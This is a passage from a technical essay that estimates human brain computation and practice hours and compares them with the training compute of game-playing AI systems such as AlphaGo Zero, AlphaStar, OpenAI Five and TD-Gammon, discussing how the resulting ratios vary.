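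He checked the range against other methods, with mixed results. One method starts with the computation a machine needs for a task that brains also perform, then scales it up to the whole brain. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. The estimate assumes that people use 1% of the visual cortex for this task, that the visual cortex contains 1–10% of the brain's neurons, and that truly human-level recognition would take 100 times as much computation as the network uses. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, his shorter account, he calls these assumptions "very made-up".

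Estimates scaled up from the retina vary much more widely. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina gives between 10^12 and 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons or synapses. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output spike by spike gives between 10^16 and 10^20. Those networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires, so Carlsmith treats them as only weak evidence for a higher figure.

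Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary FLOP erase bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Brains might avoid this limit by working in ways that erase fewer bits, but several of the experts were confident that matching the brain requires far less computation than the limit allows.

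Carlsmith did not try to find a representative group of experts, and he suspects that those who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

### Estimates since 2020

Most recent papers that need a figure still use his or one close to it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, from a range of 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature, and explains that the figure depends on which brain events one counts as operations.

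Two papers use his work in ways that could mislead anyone calculating a compute ratio. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from 10^15 and raises it by a factor of 10 to 100 to account for the brain's efficiency. The increase allows for how much less efficient machines might be. A compute ratio is meant to measure that difference, so the increase should not also be included in the human budget. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes his methods as converging on 10^15 to 10^21. That range omits the lower half of the one he finds plausible and extends up to a level he thinks the brain probably does not require.

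AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS for emulating the brain's biology in detail. It also lists an estimate of less than 10^15 FLOPS from the researcher Eric Drexler, who compared AI programs with the brain regions that do similar work.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a newer, high estimate of between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. These figures equal 86 billion neurons multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike and by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second. But that is the fastest a neuron could fire, given the minimum gap between spikes. An average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second would give about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. The paper's second method, based on the brain's storage capacity, gives 6.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It assumes a memory of 7.5 exabytes, 7,500 times the capacity that *The Cognitive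 Kardashev Scale* uses.

Research on single neurons poses the most serious challenge to the 10^13–10^17 FLOP/s range. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to copy a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron and needed seven layers to do it accurately. Running that network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron in the brain required as much, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

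Later work greatly weakened this argument. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues designed a more brain-like model with about 20 internal memories that fade at different speeds. It matched the same simulated neuron to the same standard with 53,000 adjustable parameters, and a variant needed only 8,000, compared with about 10 million for the original network. If the model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, 10^11 such neurons would need roughly 2 × 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. This is probably still too high, because about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those have comparatively few synapses. The other 20% alone would need about 3 × 10^17 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, not far above the top of Carlsmith's range.

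Other findings raise the estimate again. Both of those studies simulated a rat neuron, and human neurons seem to be more complicated. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, describes experiments in which neural networks of a fixed width copied human neurons less accurately than rat neurons at every depth tested. The human cells have larger and more intricate dendrites, the branches that receive signals. *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026) reports a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that also found that individual human neurons can perform much more complex computation than those of other mammals.

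A July 2026 study also provides direct evidence from living mice that dendrites do some processing themselves. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* reports that the researchers recorded voltages in different parts of single neurons while mice explored virtual environments. In an unfamiliar environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did. When the researchers moved a reward in a familiar environment, some dendrites kept traces of the old pattern after the cell body had adjusted.

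More processing in the dendrites may raise the FLOP count only slightly. In Carlsmith's example, a model neuron uses 1,010 FLOP to add up 1,000 inputs and then apply one nonlinear step. If the inputs instead arrive in groups of 100 on ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. But the increase could be a hundredfold or more if a neuron had hundreds of such branches and a computer had to update all of them every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived.

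None of the recent biological studies gives a figure in FLOP/s, but together they make the upper part of the range somewhat more plausible than it looked in 2020. However, the best-known argument for 10^21 FLOP/s is much weaker than it was. A central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, with a range of 10^13 to 10^17, is still reasonable.

### Hours of practice

The best evidence on practice time comes from chess. In *Skill in Chess* (1973), Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated very roughly that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions, and a good club player 1,000 to 5,000. They also knew of nobody, not even Bobby Fischer, who had become a grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense involvement in the game.

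Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) collected data from 104 chess players in Argentina for *The role of domain-specific practice, handedness, and starting age in chess*. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average, including both study alone and practice with others. The fastest took about 3,000 hours and the slowest almost 24,000. Players had to recall their practice over many years, so the individual figures may be quite inaccurate, but memory errors alone are unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

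Chess masters are also much weaker than the people these machines beat. Grandmasters rank above masters, and most grandmasters would lose heavily to a world champion. The average of 11,000 hours is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for a champion.

The other games have no equally well-known studies, so the best available figures are estimates based on the length of players' careers. Lee Sedol turned professional at 12 and was 33 when he played AlphaGo. If he spent four to eight hours a day on Go for 300 days a year in between, that comes to about 25,000 to 50,000 hours, not counting his childhood training before he turned professional.

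StarCraft II and Dota 2 are much younger games, which limits how long anyone could have practised them. StarCraft II went on sale in July 2010, and AlphaStar played TLO and MaNa in December 2018. A full-time player on the same schedule would have reached 10,000 to 20,000 hours by then. The later version of AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster rank, should perhaps be compared with someone less practised, since strong amateurs can reach that rank as well as professionals.

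Dota 2 opened to invited players in 2011, so a member of Team OG could have practised for about 9,000 to 18,000 hours by the match in April 2019. These figures leave out experience with the popular predecessors of both games, from which many professionals brought skills.

Ten thousand hours is a convenient round baseline. At the central rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, it comes to 10,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total is 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP at 10^13 FLOP/s and 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at 10^17 FLOP/s. In OpenAI's units, the central figure is 417 petaFLOP/s-days, because 10,000 hours is 417 days and the assumed rate is one petaFLOP/s.

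| Human learner | Hours | Basis | FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master | 3,000–24,000 | Survey of players | 1–9 × 10^22 |
| Chess master | 10,000–50,000 | Simon and Chase's rough estimate | 0.4–1.8 × 10^23 |
| Go champion | 25,000–50,000 | Length of career | 0.9–1.8 × 10^23 |
| StarCraft II professional | 10,000–20,000 | Age of the game | 4–7 × 10^22 |
| Dota 2 professional | 9,000–18,000 | Age of the game | 3–6 × 10^22 |
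| Dota 2 team of five | 45,000–90,000 | Age of the game | 1.6–3.2 × 10^23 |

Better data on practice would not narrow the estimates of human learning computation much. The estimates in the table span a factor of about 30, while the brain's compute rate could be a hundred times lower or higher than the rate used in the last column.

### The whole brain or only part of it

Counting the whole brain's computation includes work that the machines did not have to do. They received positions as numbers, and did not have to recognise stones in a camera image or move a mouse by hand. Counting only the part of the brain that the game uses would seem fairer to the human. If that part were a tenth of the brain, the total for 10,000 hours would fall to 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

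But nobody knows what the right fraction is. Neuroscientists once tended to assign each region of the cortex its own function, but that view has lost support. Carlsmith cites experiments in which a mouse's movements predicted activity in its primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In another experiment, neurons there responded differently to identical sights depending on where the mouse was in a virtual corridor. If the visual cortex also processes information about movement and location, it is hard to say which parts of the brain a person uses for Go.

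The estimate would also depend on whether it is based on neuron count, mass or energy use. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and it uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. Leaving it out would therefore lower an estimate based on neuron count much more than one based on mass or energy.

The way machine computation is counted is also a reason to count the whole brain. The totals for AlphaZero and the other programs include every operation in the network, whether or not it contributed to a good move. Some of that computation is surely wasted, but nobody subtracts it. Counting the whole brain treats human learners the same way, by multiplying a rate of computation by the time spent learning. The result is an estimate of the computation the learner used, which could be much more than the skill required.

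### Practice or the whole of childhood

AlphaZero began with random parameters, while a child playing a first game of Go can already understand the rules when someone explains them, anticipate that an opponent will have plans, and follow a teacher's explanation of why a move was bad. The child acquired those abilities through years of brain activity that a count of practice hours leaves out.

The lifetime anchor counts 32 years of brain computation, or 10^24 FLOP, which is 28 times the computation in 10,000 hours of practice. Counting only the first 18 years gives 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 16 times the computation in practice. The 32-year and 18-year totals include sleep, when the brain still uses energy and may strengthen what it learned during the day.

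Counting all of a childhood's computation toward Go is too much, because the same childhood also taught the player to speak, read and cross a road. There is no single correct way to divide the computation among these skills. If a childhood supports a hundred skills and each gets an equal share, Go's share is 10^22 FLOP, which is less than the computation spent practicing the game. If we count only the extra computation a person needs to learn Go, the share is zero, because the childhood would have happened anyway.

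Whether to count a human expert's childhood or only their practice depends on what the ratio is for. Childhood belongs in the total if the question is how much computation it takes to turn an untrained system into a Go expert, because the machine's total also starts from an untrained system. Practice alone is the better measure of the computation needed to add one skill to a learner that already has many others.

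### The students who do not become champions

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that even a full lifetime of one person's brain computation is far too low an estimate, because no one can take an arbitrary child and train them into a Go champion. Many people have to take up the game for a few to reach that level. By contrast, every training run of MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero that learns without being given the rules, produces a player of champion strength.

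Branwen's lowest estimate counts only the children who enrol full-time in Go schools hoping to turn professional. There must be at least tens of thousands of them for each champion. A middle estimate counts the hundred million or so people who know how to play, and the highest counts the 1.4 billion people in China, South Korea and Japan. The champion declines after five to ten years and the search starts again, while the trained network keeps its strength indefinitely.

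In the lowest estimate, 10,000 students each practise for 5,000 hours before giving up or reaching their limit. At the central brain compute rate, their combined practice takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 5,000 times the budget for one expert and hundreds of times more than the largest of the game-playing AIs' training runs.

One reply to Branwen was that those brains were learning more than Go. Professional players also cook, file their taxes and watch television, and society produces them as a by-product of raising people who can do many things. On this view, playing Go brilliantly while also seeing in three dimensions is a harder task than playing Go brilliantly. Branwen answered that the computation behind the other abilities still counts, because someone who wants a Go champion doesn't need Lee Sedol to see in three dimensions.

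Counting the lifetime brain computation of every student, including those who were rejected, makes sense if the aim is to produce a champion with as little computation as possible. It works less well as a measure of learning efficiency, because that computation also produced the students' other abilities. Those abilities are a reason not to attribute all of a student's lifetime computation to Go, but they don't justify leaving out the thousands of hours that rejected students spent on the game.

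The larger weakness in Branwen's argument is that it combines learning with selection. A rejected student's practice does not make the champion stronger, except when the two play each other. Most of the 1.4 billion people in the highest estimate have never studied Go. A large population makes it more likely that someone exceptional is born, but this takes no computation on Go.

The multiplier also depends on the level of play used for the comparison. The same schools produce many professionals for each champion, and AlphaGo's first milestone was a win over Fan Hui, a professional who was not the world's best player. If one student in fifty became a professional, we would count fifty students' practice for each professional, and the multiplier would be 50, far less than 5,000.

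The practice studies have a selection bias because they report the hours of people who succeeded. The average master had practised for 11,000 hours, but some of Gobet and Campitelli's players had practised for more than 20,000 hours without becoming masters. Counting the hours of players who fail, the expected hours of practice needed to produce a master from people of unknown talent are higher than 11,000.

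A fair version of the argument would also apply to machines, because the totals for the game-playing programs leave out developers' failed designs and training runs. Branwen accepts that research can use 10 to 100 times the compute of the final run, but points out that developers do this research only once.

A smaller adjustment is to count the opponent's computation, as the machine figures do. Self-play totals include the computation for both sides of the board, and AlphaStar's total covers a whole league of training opponents. Including the brain of a human learner's opponent could as much as double the human estimate for the hours spent playing.

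### Inherited theory

Human players learn from other people's play as well as their own. Go students learn standard openings and corner sequences, developed over centuries, from teachers and books. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had to find equivalent moves themselves.

A rough multiplier for this inheritance can be calculated from invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose that 1,000 strong players developed most of modern Go theory over the past four centuries, and that each spent 30,000 hours on the game. Their combined 30 million hours took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 3,000 times the figure for one expert. For StarCraft II, which had existed for only eight years when AlphaStar played, assuming 500 professionals with 10,000 hours each gives a multiplier of 500.

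Attributing all 30 million of those hours to one player overstates that player's share, because everyone who studies the game uses the same theory. Divided among ten million students, the hours come to three each. Much of the original work also repeated earlier work, so a single efficient learner could probably have reached the same conclusions with less play. The multiplier for inherited theory could therefore be anywhere from just above 1 to a few thousand.

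Some of the machines, including AlphaStar and the first version of AlphaGo, also started by imitating people. AlphaGo learned from 160,000 games between strong players. If each game lasted an hour, the two players' brains performed a combined 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3,000 times the computation in AlphaGo's training run. If an estimate for human players includes the computation behind the theory they inherited, the estimate for a machine should include the human play behind its training data, which makes AlphaGo look much less efficient.

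### Evolution

Human experts also benefit from evolution, which shaped a brain that learns quickly from little experience. Cotra's 2020 report puts the computation in all animal nervous systems over the history of evolution at about 10^41 FLOP. This is around 3 × 10^18 times the brain computation an expert uses while practicing, so including it would make every machine look extremely efficient by comparison.

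Very little of that computation could have contributed directly to a Go player's skill. The human genome has about three billion letters, so it can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. One measurement Carlsmith cites suggests that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, so even 10^14 synapses could hold about 80,000 times as much information as the genome. Most of the detail in an adult brain must therefore come from development and experience. Evolution also did not select for skill at Go. It could supply only a general design for a brain, including its rules for learning.

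AlphaZero's design also depends on evolution, because engineers used their evolved brains to choose its network structure, search method and training rule. Adding evolution's 10^41 FLOP to both sides would bring the ratio so close to 1 that it would be useless for comparing the two learners. It makes more sense to leave evolution out of the sum and treat it as one reason people need so little practice.

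The table compares these budgets, using 10,000 hours of whole-brain practice as the baseline. Every total except the one for evolution would be a hundred times smaller if the brain ran at 10^13 FLOP/s and a hundred times larger if it ran at 10^17 FLOP/s.

| What counts as the human's learning | Multiple of the baseline | FLOP at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, charging a tenth of the brain | 0.1 | 3.6 × 10^21 |
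| Practice, charging the whole brain | 1 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| Practice, including opponents' brains | Up to 2 | Up to 7 × 10^22 |
| Whole life to age 18 | 16 | 5.7 × 10^23 |
| Whole life to age 32 | 28 | 10^24 |
| Four centuries of Go theory, charged to one player | 3,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 Go students with 5,000 hours each | 5,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| All of evolution | 3 × 10^18 | 10^41 |

The whole-brain practice budget is the closest match to training compute as companies report it. Both count the computation of one successful learner from its first game onwards, and both leave out failed attempts and the work of designing the learner. The biggest mismatch is childhood, because AlphaZero had nothing comparable before its first game. Correcting for this would multiply the human budget by up to 28.

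## The ratios, game by game

If the brain runs at the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, the largest training runs for Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 each used between one and seven times as much computation as a human expert's brain does in 10,000 hours of practice. Because the brain's rate is uncertain, any of these ratios could be as high as several hundred or as low as a few hundredths.

The table shows each system's training compute divided by the human total for practice alone (3.6 × 10^22 FLOP) and for a whole life to age 32 (10^24 FLOP). The fourth column recalculates the practice ratio with the brain running at 10^17 FLOP/s, which gives the low end, and at 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives the high end. These brain speeds would also shift the last column by a factor of 100 in each direction.

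| System and run | Training FLOP | Ratio to 10,000 hours of practice | Same ratio across the brain's range | Ratio to a life to age 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 4 × 10^20 | 0.01 | 0.0001–1 | 0.0004 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 2 × 10^21 | 0.06 | 0.0006–6 | 0.002 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, first 36 hours | 1 × 10^22 | 0.3 | 0.003–30 | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 1.6–2.4 × 10^23 | 4.5–6.7 | 0.04–670 | 0.16–0.24 |
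| AlphaZero, chess | 0.5–1 × 10^22 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.001–28 | 0.005–0.01 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 34 hours | 2–4 × 10^22 | 0.6–1.1 | 0.006–110 | 0.02–0.04 |
| AlphaStar | 0.5–2 × 10^23 | 1.4–5.6 | 0.01–560 | 0.05–0.2 |
| OpenAI Five, updates alone, against one player | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.9 | 0.02–190 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI Five with self-play, against one player | 0.9–1.3 × 10^23 | 2.5–3.6 | 0.03–360 | 0.09–0.13 |
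| OpenAI Five with self-play, against a team of five | 0.9–1.3 × 10^23 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.005–70 | 0.02–0.03 |

OpenAI's published total for OpenAI Five gives a ratio of 1.9 when compared with one human player and 0.4 when compared with a team of five. Both ratios are minimums, because the total leaves out the computation for choosing moves in self-play. For AlphaStar, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP gives a ratio of about 3, in the middle of the range in the table.

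Multiplying a ratio in the third column by the central brain rate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives the break-even rate, the brain rate at which the person and the machine would have used equal computation. For example, AlphaGo Zero's longer run used as much computation as 10,000 hours of practice if the brain runs at 4.5–6.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The break-even rates for all the large runs are well inside the plausible range, so it is unclear whether the machine or the person used more. The first AlphaGo's break-even rate is about 10^13 FLOP/s, at the very bottom of the range, so it probably used less computation than a human expert does, although it also learned from 160,000 human games.

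The ratios move closer to one when they are calculated with each game's own practice hours. At the central rate, a Go champion with 25,000 to 50,000 hours of practice has used 0.9–1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so AlphaGo Zero's longer run used an estimated 0.9 to 2.7 times as much.

The ratio depends much more on what counts as training than on the hours. Without self-play, AlphaGo Zero's ratio would be 0.02. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used AlphaGo Zero as a test case when proposing how to count training compute under the EU's AI Act. It estimates that the program spent 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP choosing each self-play move and only 10^11 FLOP training on it afterwards. Under the proposed rule, developers would count any computation that creates training material specific to the current state of the model. Self-play would count because its positions would be much less useful for training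 a different network. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* also lists AlphaGo Zero among the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a total it reaches only if self-play is included.

The per-move figure agrees with the operation count behind the table's upper total, which assumes 150 moves a game. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* uses an average of 211 moves, which would make the ratio about 9.

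AlphaZero's Go ratio also depends on the version. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a later account of the program, gives a training time of 13 days for Go, compared with 34 hours in the 2017 paper. If DeepMind used the same hardware throughout, the longer run took about nine times as much computation, and the ratio is 5 to 10.

### Far more play, far less computation per second

A ratio near one suggests that the machines learned about as efficiently as people. But the ratio is the product of two factors, and the machines differed enormously from people on both:

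**compute ratio = (machine play ÷ human play) × (machine FLOP per second of play ÷ brain compute rate)**

For OpenAI Five, using the published total for updates alone:

1. The system played 45,000 years of Dota 2, or 1.4 × 10^12 seconds. Ten thousand hours is 3.6 × 10^7 seconds, so the experience ratio is about 39,000.
2. Spreading 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP over 1.4 × 10^12 seconds gives 4.7 × 10^10 FLOP per second of play.
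3. Dividing by the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s gives about 0.00005, or one part in 20,000.
4. The product of 39,000 and the unrounded value of that fraction is 1.9.

Estimating step 2 from the size of the network gives a similar figure. Berner and colleagues put the network at about 159 million parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per decision, and training triples that to 6 FLOP. With five characters each making 7.5 decisions a second, the total is 159 million × 6 × 5 × 7.5, or 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP per second of play. This is about a quarter lower than the first figure, which is close for such a simple estimate.

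So OpenAI Five had as much playing time as 39,000 professionals put together, and learned from it with a network that did a tiny fraction of a brain's computation. It was tens of thousands of times less efficient than a person in its use of experience, but may have been roughly as efficient in its use of computation. The first claim is much more secure, because the experience ratio doesn't depend on the brain's compute rate. If the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, the fraction in step 3 rises to 0.005 and the compute ratio to 190, but the experience ratio is still 39,000.

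The same calculation for the other systems needs more assumptions. For AlphaStar, it uses the rough estimate of 7,500 years of play across the league. For Go, games are a better unit than seconds, because a program can play a game much faster than a person. If a person's practice consists entirely of hour-long games, 10,000 hours is 10,000 games. Real players spend much of that time studying, so they play fewer games and the experience ratio is higher. The compute ratio stays the same, because the human's computation per game rises by the same factor.

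| System and run | Machine play ÷ human play | Machine computation ÷ brain computation, for the same amount of play | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, updates alone | 39,000 | 0.00005 | 1.9 |
| AlphaStar, whole league | About 6,600 | 0.0002–0.0008 | 1.4–5.6 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 2,900 | 0.0023 | 6.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks, all three days | 490 | 0.0011 | 0.6 |

AlphaGo Zero's longer run has the highest compute ratio in this table, but it involved less than a tenth as much extra play as OpenAI Five. It used far more computation on each game because it searched before every move. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) notes that programs had mastered Go only with model-based reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses a model of the game to look ahead, while the Dota 2 and StarCraft II systems relied mainly on methods without such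 a model.

### Backgammon, poker and the size of the spread

Some programs reached expert level with so little computation that their ratios are far below one even under the most generous assumptions. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network estimated the chance of winning from each position, and training adjusted each estimate towards the network's estimate one move later. In 1994, Tesauro described its play as master-level.

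Epoch AI puts TD-Gammon's training compute at 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does that much computation in 18 milliseconds. The ratio of TD-Gammon's training compute to the brain's computation over 10,000 hours of practice is 5 × 10^-10, or one part in two billion.

That estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. OpenAI aims only for the right order of magnitude when it estimates the compute of pre-2012 systems. Epoch AI's figure may also leave out some self-play, as its AlphaZero figure does, and during self-play TD-Gammon had to compare the legal moves on every turn. But even if the true total were 31 times higher, the widest error Epoch AI's confidence labels allow for, and the brain ran at only 10^13 FLOP/s, the ratio would still be less than two millionths.

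Poker programs also needed little compute, but they learned differently. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of game-playing systems, describes the method behind two of them, Libratus and DeepStack. In counterfactual regret minimisation, a program repeatedly calculates how much better it would have done with each action it did not take, a quantity called regret, and shifts its strategy towards the actions with the most regret. In two-player poker, this approaches a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. The full game is too large for this, so the designers simplified it, for example by treating similar bet sizes as the same.

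The table adds Pluribus, a 2019 program that played multiplayer poker at a superhuman level, and two video-game systems. DeepMind's FTW played Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III. OpenAI's 2017 bot beat top professionals at one-on-one Dota 2. All training compute figures are from Epoch AI.

| Program | Game | Training FLOP | Time a brain takes at 10^15 FLOP/s | Ratio to 10,000 hours |
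|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 | 0.018 seconds | 5 × 10^-10 |
| Pluribus | Poker, several players | 6.6 × 10^16 | 66 seconds | 2 × 10^-6 |
| DeepStack | Poker, two players | 1.4 × 10^19 | 4 hours | 0.0004 |
| FTW | Capture the Flag | 3.5 × 10^19 | 10 hours | 0.001 |
| Libratus | Poker, two players | 5.5 × 10^20 | 6 days | 0.015 |
| OpenAI's 2017 bot | Dota 2, one against one | 6 × 10^20 | 7 days | 0.017 |

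Training compute understates how much computation some of the poker programs needed to play well. Libratus works out a new, more detailed strategy for the later betting rounds while a hand is in progress, and DeepStack works out a new strategy at every decision. Yin and colleagues report that DeepStack takes up to five seconds per decision on one GPU. Five seconds at a third of the peak speed typical of GPUs at the time is around 10^13 FLOP, about as much as TD-Gammon's whole training.

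The ratios span a factor of about ten billion, from TD-Gammon to AlphaGo Zero's longer run. Uncertainty about the brain's compute rate doesn't affect this spread, because the same rate is in the denominator of both ratios and cancels when one is divided by the other. Different practice times could account for a factor of perhaps ten or thirty. The rest comes from the machines, so a ratio mostly reflects how much compute a particular program used.

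This counts against a single constant ratio *k* between machine and human learning. Multiplying TD-Gammon's *k* by the 10^24 FLOP of a human life would put the training compute for transformative AI at 5 × 10^14 FLOP, about a thousandth of what AlexNet used to learn to label photographs.

The ratio varies widely even within one game. In poker, Libratus took about 8,000 times as much training compute as Pluribus, although Pluribus played against more opponents at once. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same work, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In Dota 2, the ratio is 0.017 for the one-against-one bot and at least 1.9 for the team version.

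The ratios vary much less if only the large runs in Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 are counted. A defender of a constant *k* could exclude backgammon and poker as too simple, which is reasonable if transformative AI will need large neural networks trained on difficult tasks. But the remaining ratios may be similar more because of what the companies could afford between 2017 and 2019 than because of the games.

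OpenAI Five's history supports that explanation. The version that lost to professionals in August 2018 had used about an eighth as much compute as the one that beat OG, for a ratio of roughly 0.24, counting updates alone. OpenAI said in its April 2019 announcement of the victory that it had already devoted most of the project's compute to a single model by the time of the 2018 loss, so the only way to use more was to train for longer. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 one. Rerun, the second training run, produced an even stronger player at a ratio of about 0.36.

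The ratios don't follow the apparent difficulty of the games either. Dota 2 has hidden information and teamwork, which Go lacks, and requires far more decisions per game. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions at each decision, compared with around 250 in Go. Yet OpenAI Five's training took less computation than AlphaGo Zero's longer run.

### Whether the machines matched human skill

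All these ratios assume that the person and the machine learned the same skill, which is only partly true for OpenAI Five. The 17 characters it could handle allow 6,188 different teams of five, while the full game's 117 allow about 168 million. When OpenAI (2018) first described the system, it said the limits on characters at that stage made the game "very different" from elite play.

OpenAI had difficulty adding more characters. Going from 5 to 18 had hardly slowed training, so the team expected larger pools to work as well. But after several weeks of training with pools of up to 25, the system played the new characters only at about the 95th percentile of human players. OpenAI reported that its play with them was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. The team did not know whether the network was too small, the new characters just needed more training,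 or the matchmaking had to change.

The human total, however, covers practice at the full game. If training compute grew in proportion to the number of characters, covering all 117 would take about seven times as much, raising the ratio from 1.9 to 13. Nobody has tested whether compute grows that way. Much of what the system learned about fighting and moving around the map presumably applied to every character, which would make the increase smaller, but the trouble with 25 characters suggests that the increase might not be smaller.

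Human-written rules also handled some decisions, including the order in which characters bought items and learned abilities. In 2018, a commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot* argued that the restrictions removed much of the game's long-term planning, such as choosing characters and items to suit the enemy team. By 2019 the system took part in choosing characters, from its smaller pool, but it still used scripts to buy items.

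Within those limits, OpenAI Five was very hard to beat. After the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and only 29 of the 3,193 teams won any. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, and some may have left for reasons other than losing, but its win rate is still 99.0% without those games.

Some of OpenAI Five's strength came from how it received information. People have to click around the map to check details that the program saw all at once. The version that beat OG reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, and the 2018 version in 80, compared with about 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. These advantages required almost no training compute, and people cannot acquire them through practice.

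AlphaStar played a fuller version of its game, but the best professionals still ranked above it. A fairer comparison would use a person at the same rank, who may have practised less than a professional. If that person needed 5,000 hours of practice, AlphaStar's ratio would double to between 3 and 11. Matching the best professionals would have taken more computation, but AlphaStar's training results do not show how much.

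In Go, the longer AlphaGo Zero run has the opposite problem, since it produced a program far stronger than any person. The ratio for matching human experts is closer to the 0.3 that the shorter run reached after 36 hours. AlphaGo Zero's strength also depends on search during matches. Without search, the final network was 2,130 Elo points weaker, a gap at which the weaker player should win about five games in a million.

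Training compute leaves out the search that some programs do during play. People also look ahead when they play, so search does not make the comparison unfair. DeepMind says that AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions a second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish. Each AlphaZero evaluation takes about 3 × 10^9 FLOP, so the program ran at about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or a fifth of the central estimate for the brain. OpenAI Five, which did not search, needed only about 10^10 FLOP/s to control all five characters. AlphaZero's computation during a three-hour match would add less than a thousandth to its training total, but it would be a much weaker player without that computation.

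Elo ratings and win rates also rank players on a single scale, which can't show that a player is weak against particular opponents. Yin and colleagues point out that most games are partly intransitive, which means that player A can beat B and lose to C, even though B usually beats C. A program can therefore defeat a world champion and still have a weakness that a much worse player could exploit. OpenAI knew its one-against-one Dota 2 bot had such weaknesses. During development, one human tester beat it consistently until the team made the training games more varied.

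Superhuman Go programs also have exploitable weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a strong open-source program that learned mainly through self-play, and it won more than 97% of their games. The opponent was poor at ordinary Go but won by luring KataGo into blunders, most famously by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. Human experts learned this tactic and beat KataGo without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

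DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders could not try the attack on it, but it was trained similarly and likely has the same kind of weakness. A human professional would probably notice the danger to the surrounded stones. If equal skill includes being that hard to fool, even AlphaGo Zero's longer run may not have reached it, and the ratio of 4.5 to 6.7 for Go would be too low.

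## Why the machines needed so much more play

OpenAI Five practised for about 39,000 times as long as a human professional. This may be partly because people know a great deal about the world before they first play a game, and they learn from teachers and books as well as from winning and losing. Developers also had little reason to limit play, because computers could simulate it cheaply.

The gap is much smaller in Go than the factor of tens of thousands in Dota 2, especially when the program and the person are about equally strong. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million, or 50 times as many, when it overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat him. By the end of its 40-day run it had played 580 times as many, but by then it was far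 stronger than any person, so the factor to explain in Go is about 50.

### What people know before they start

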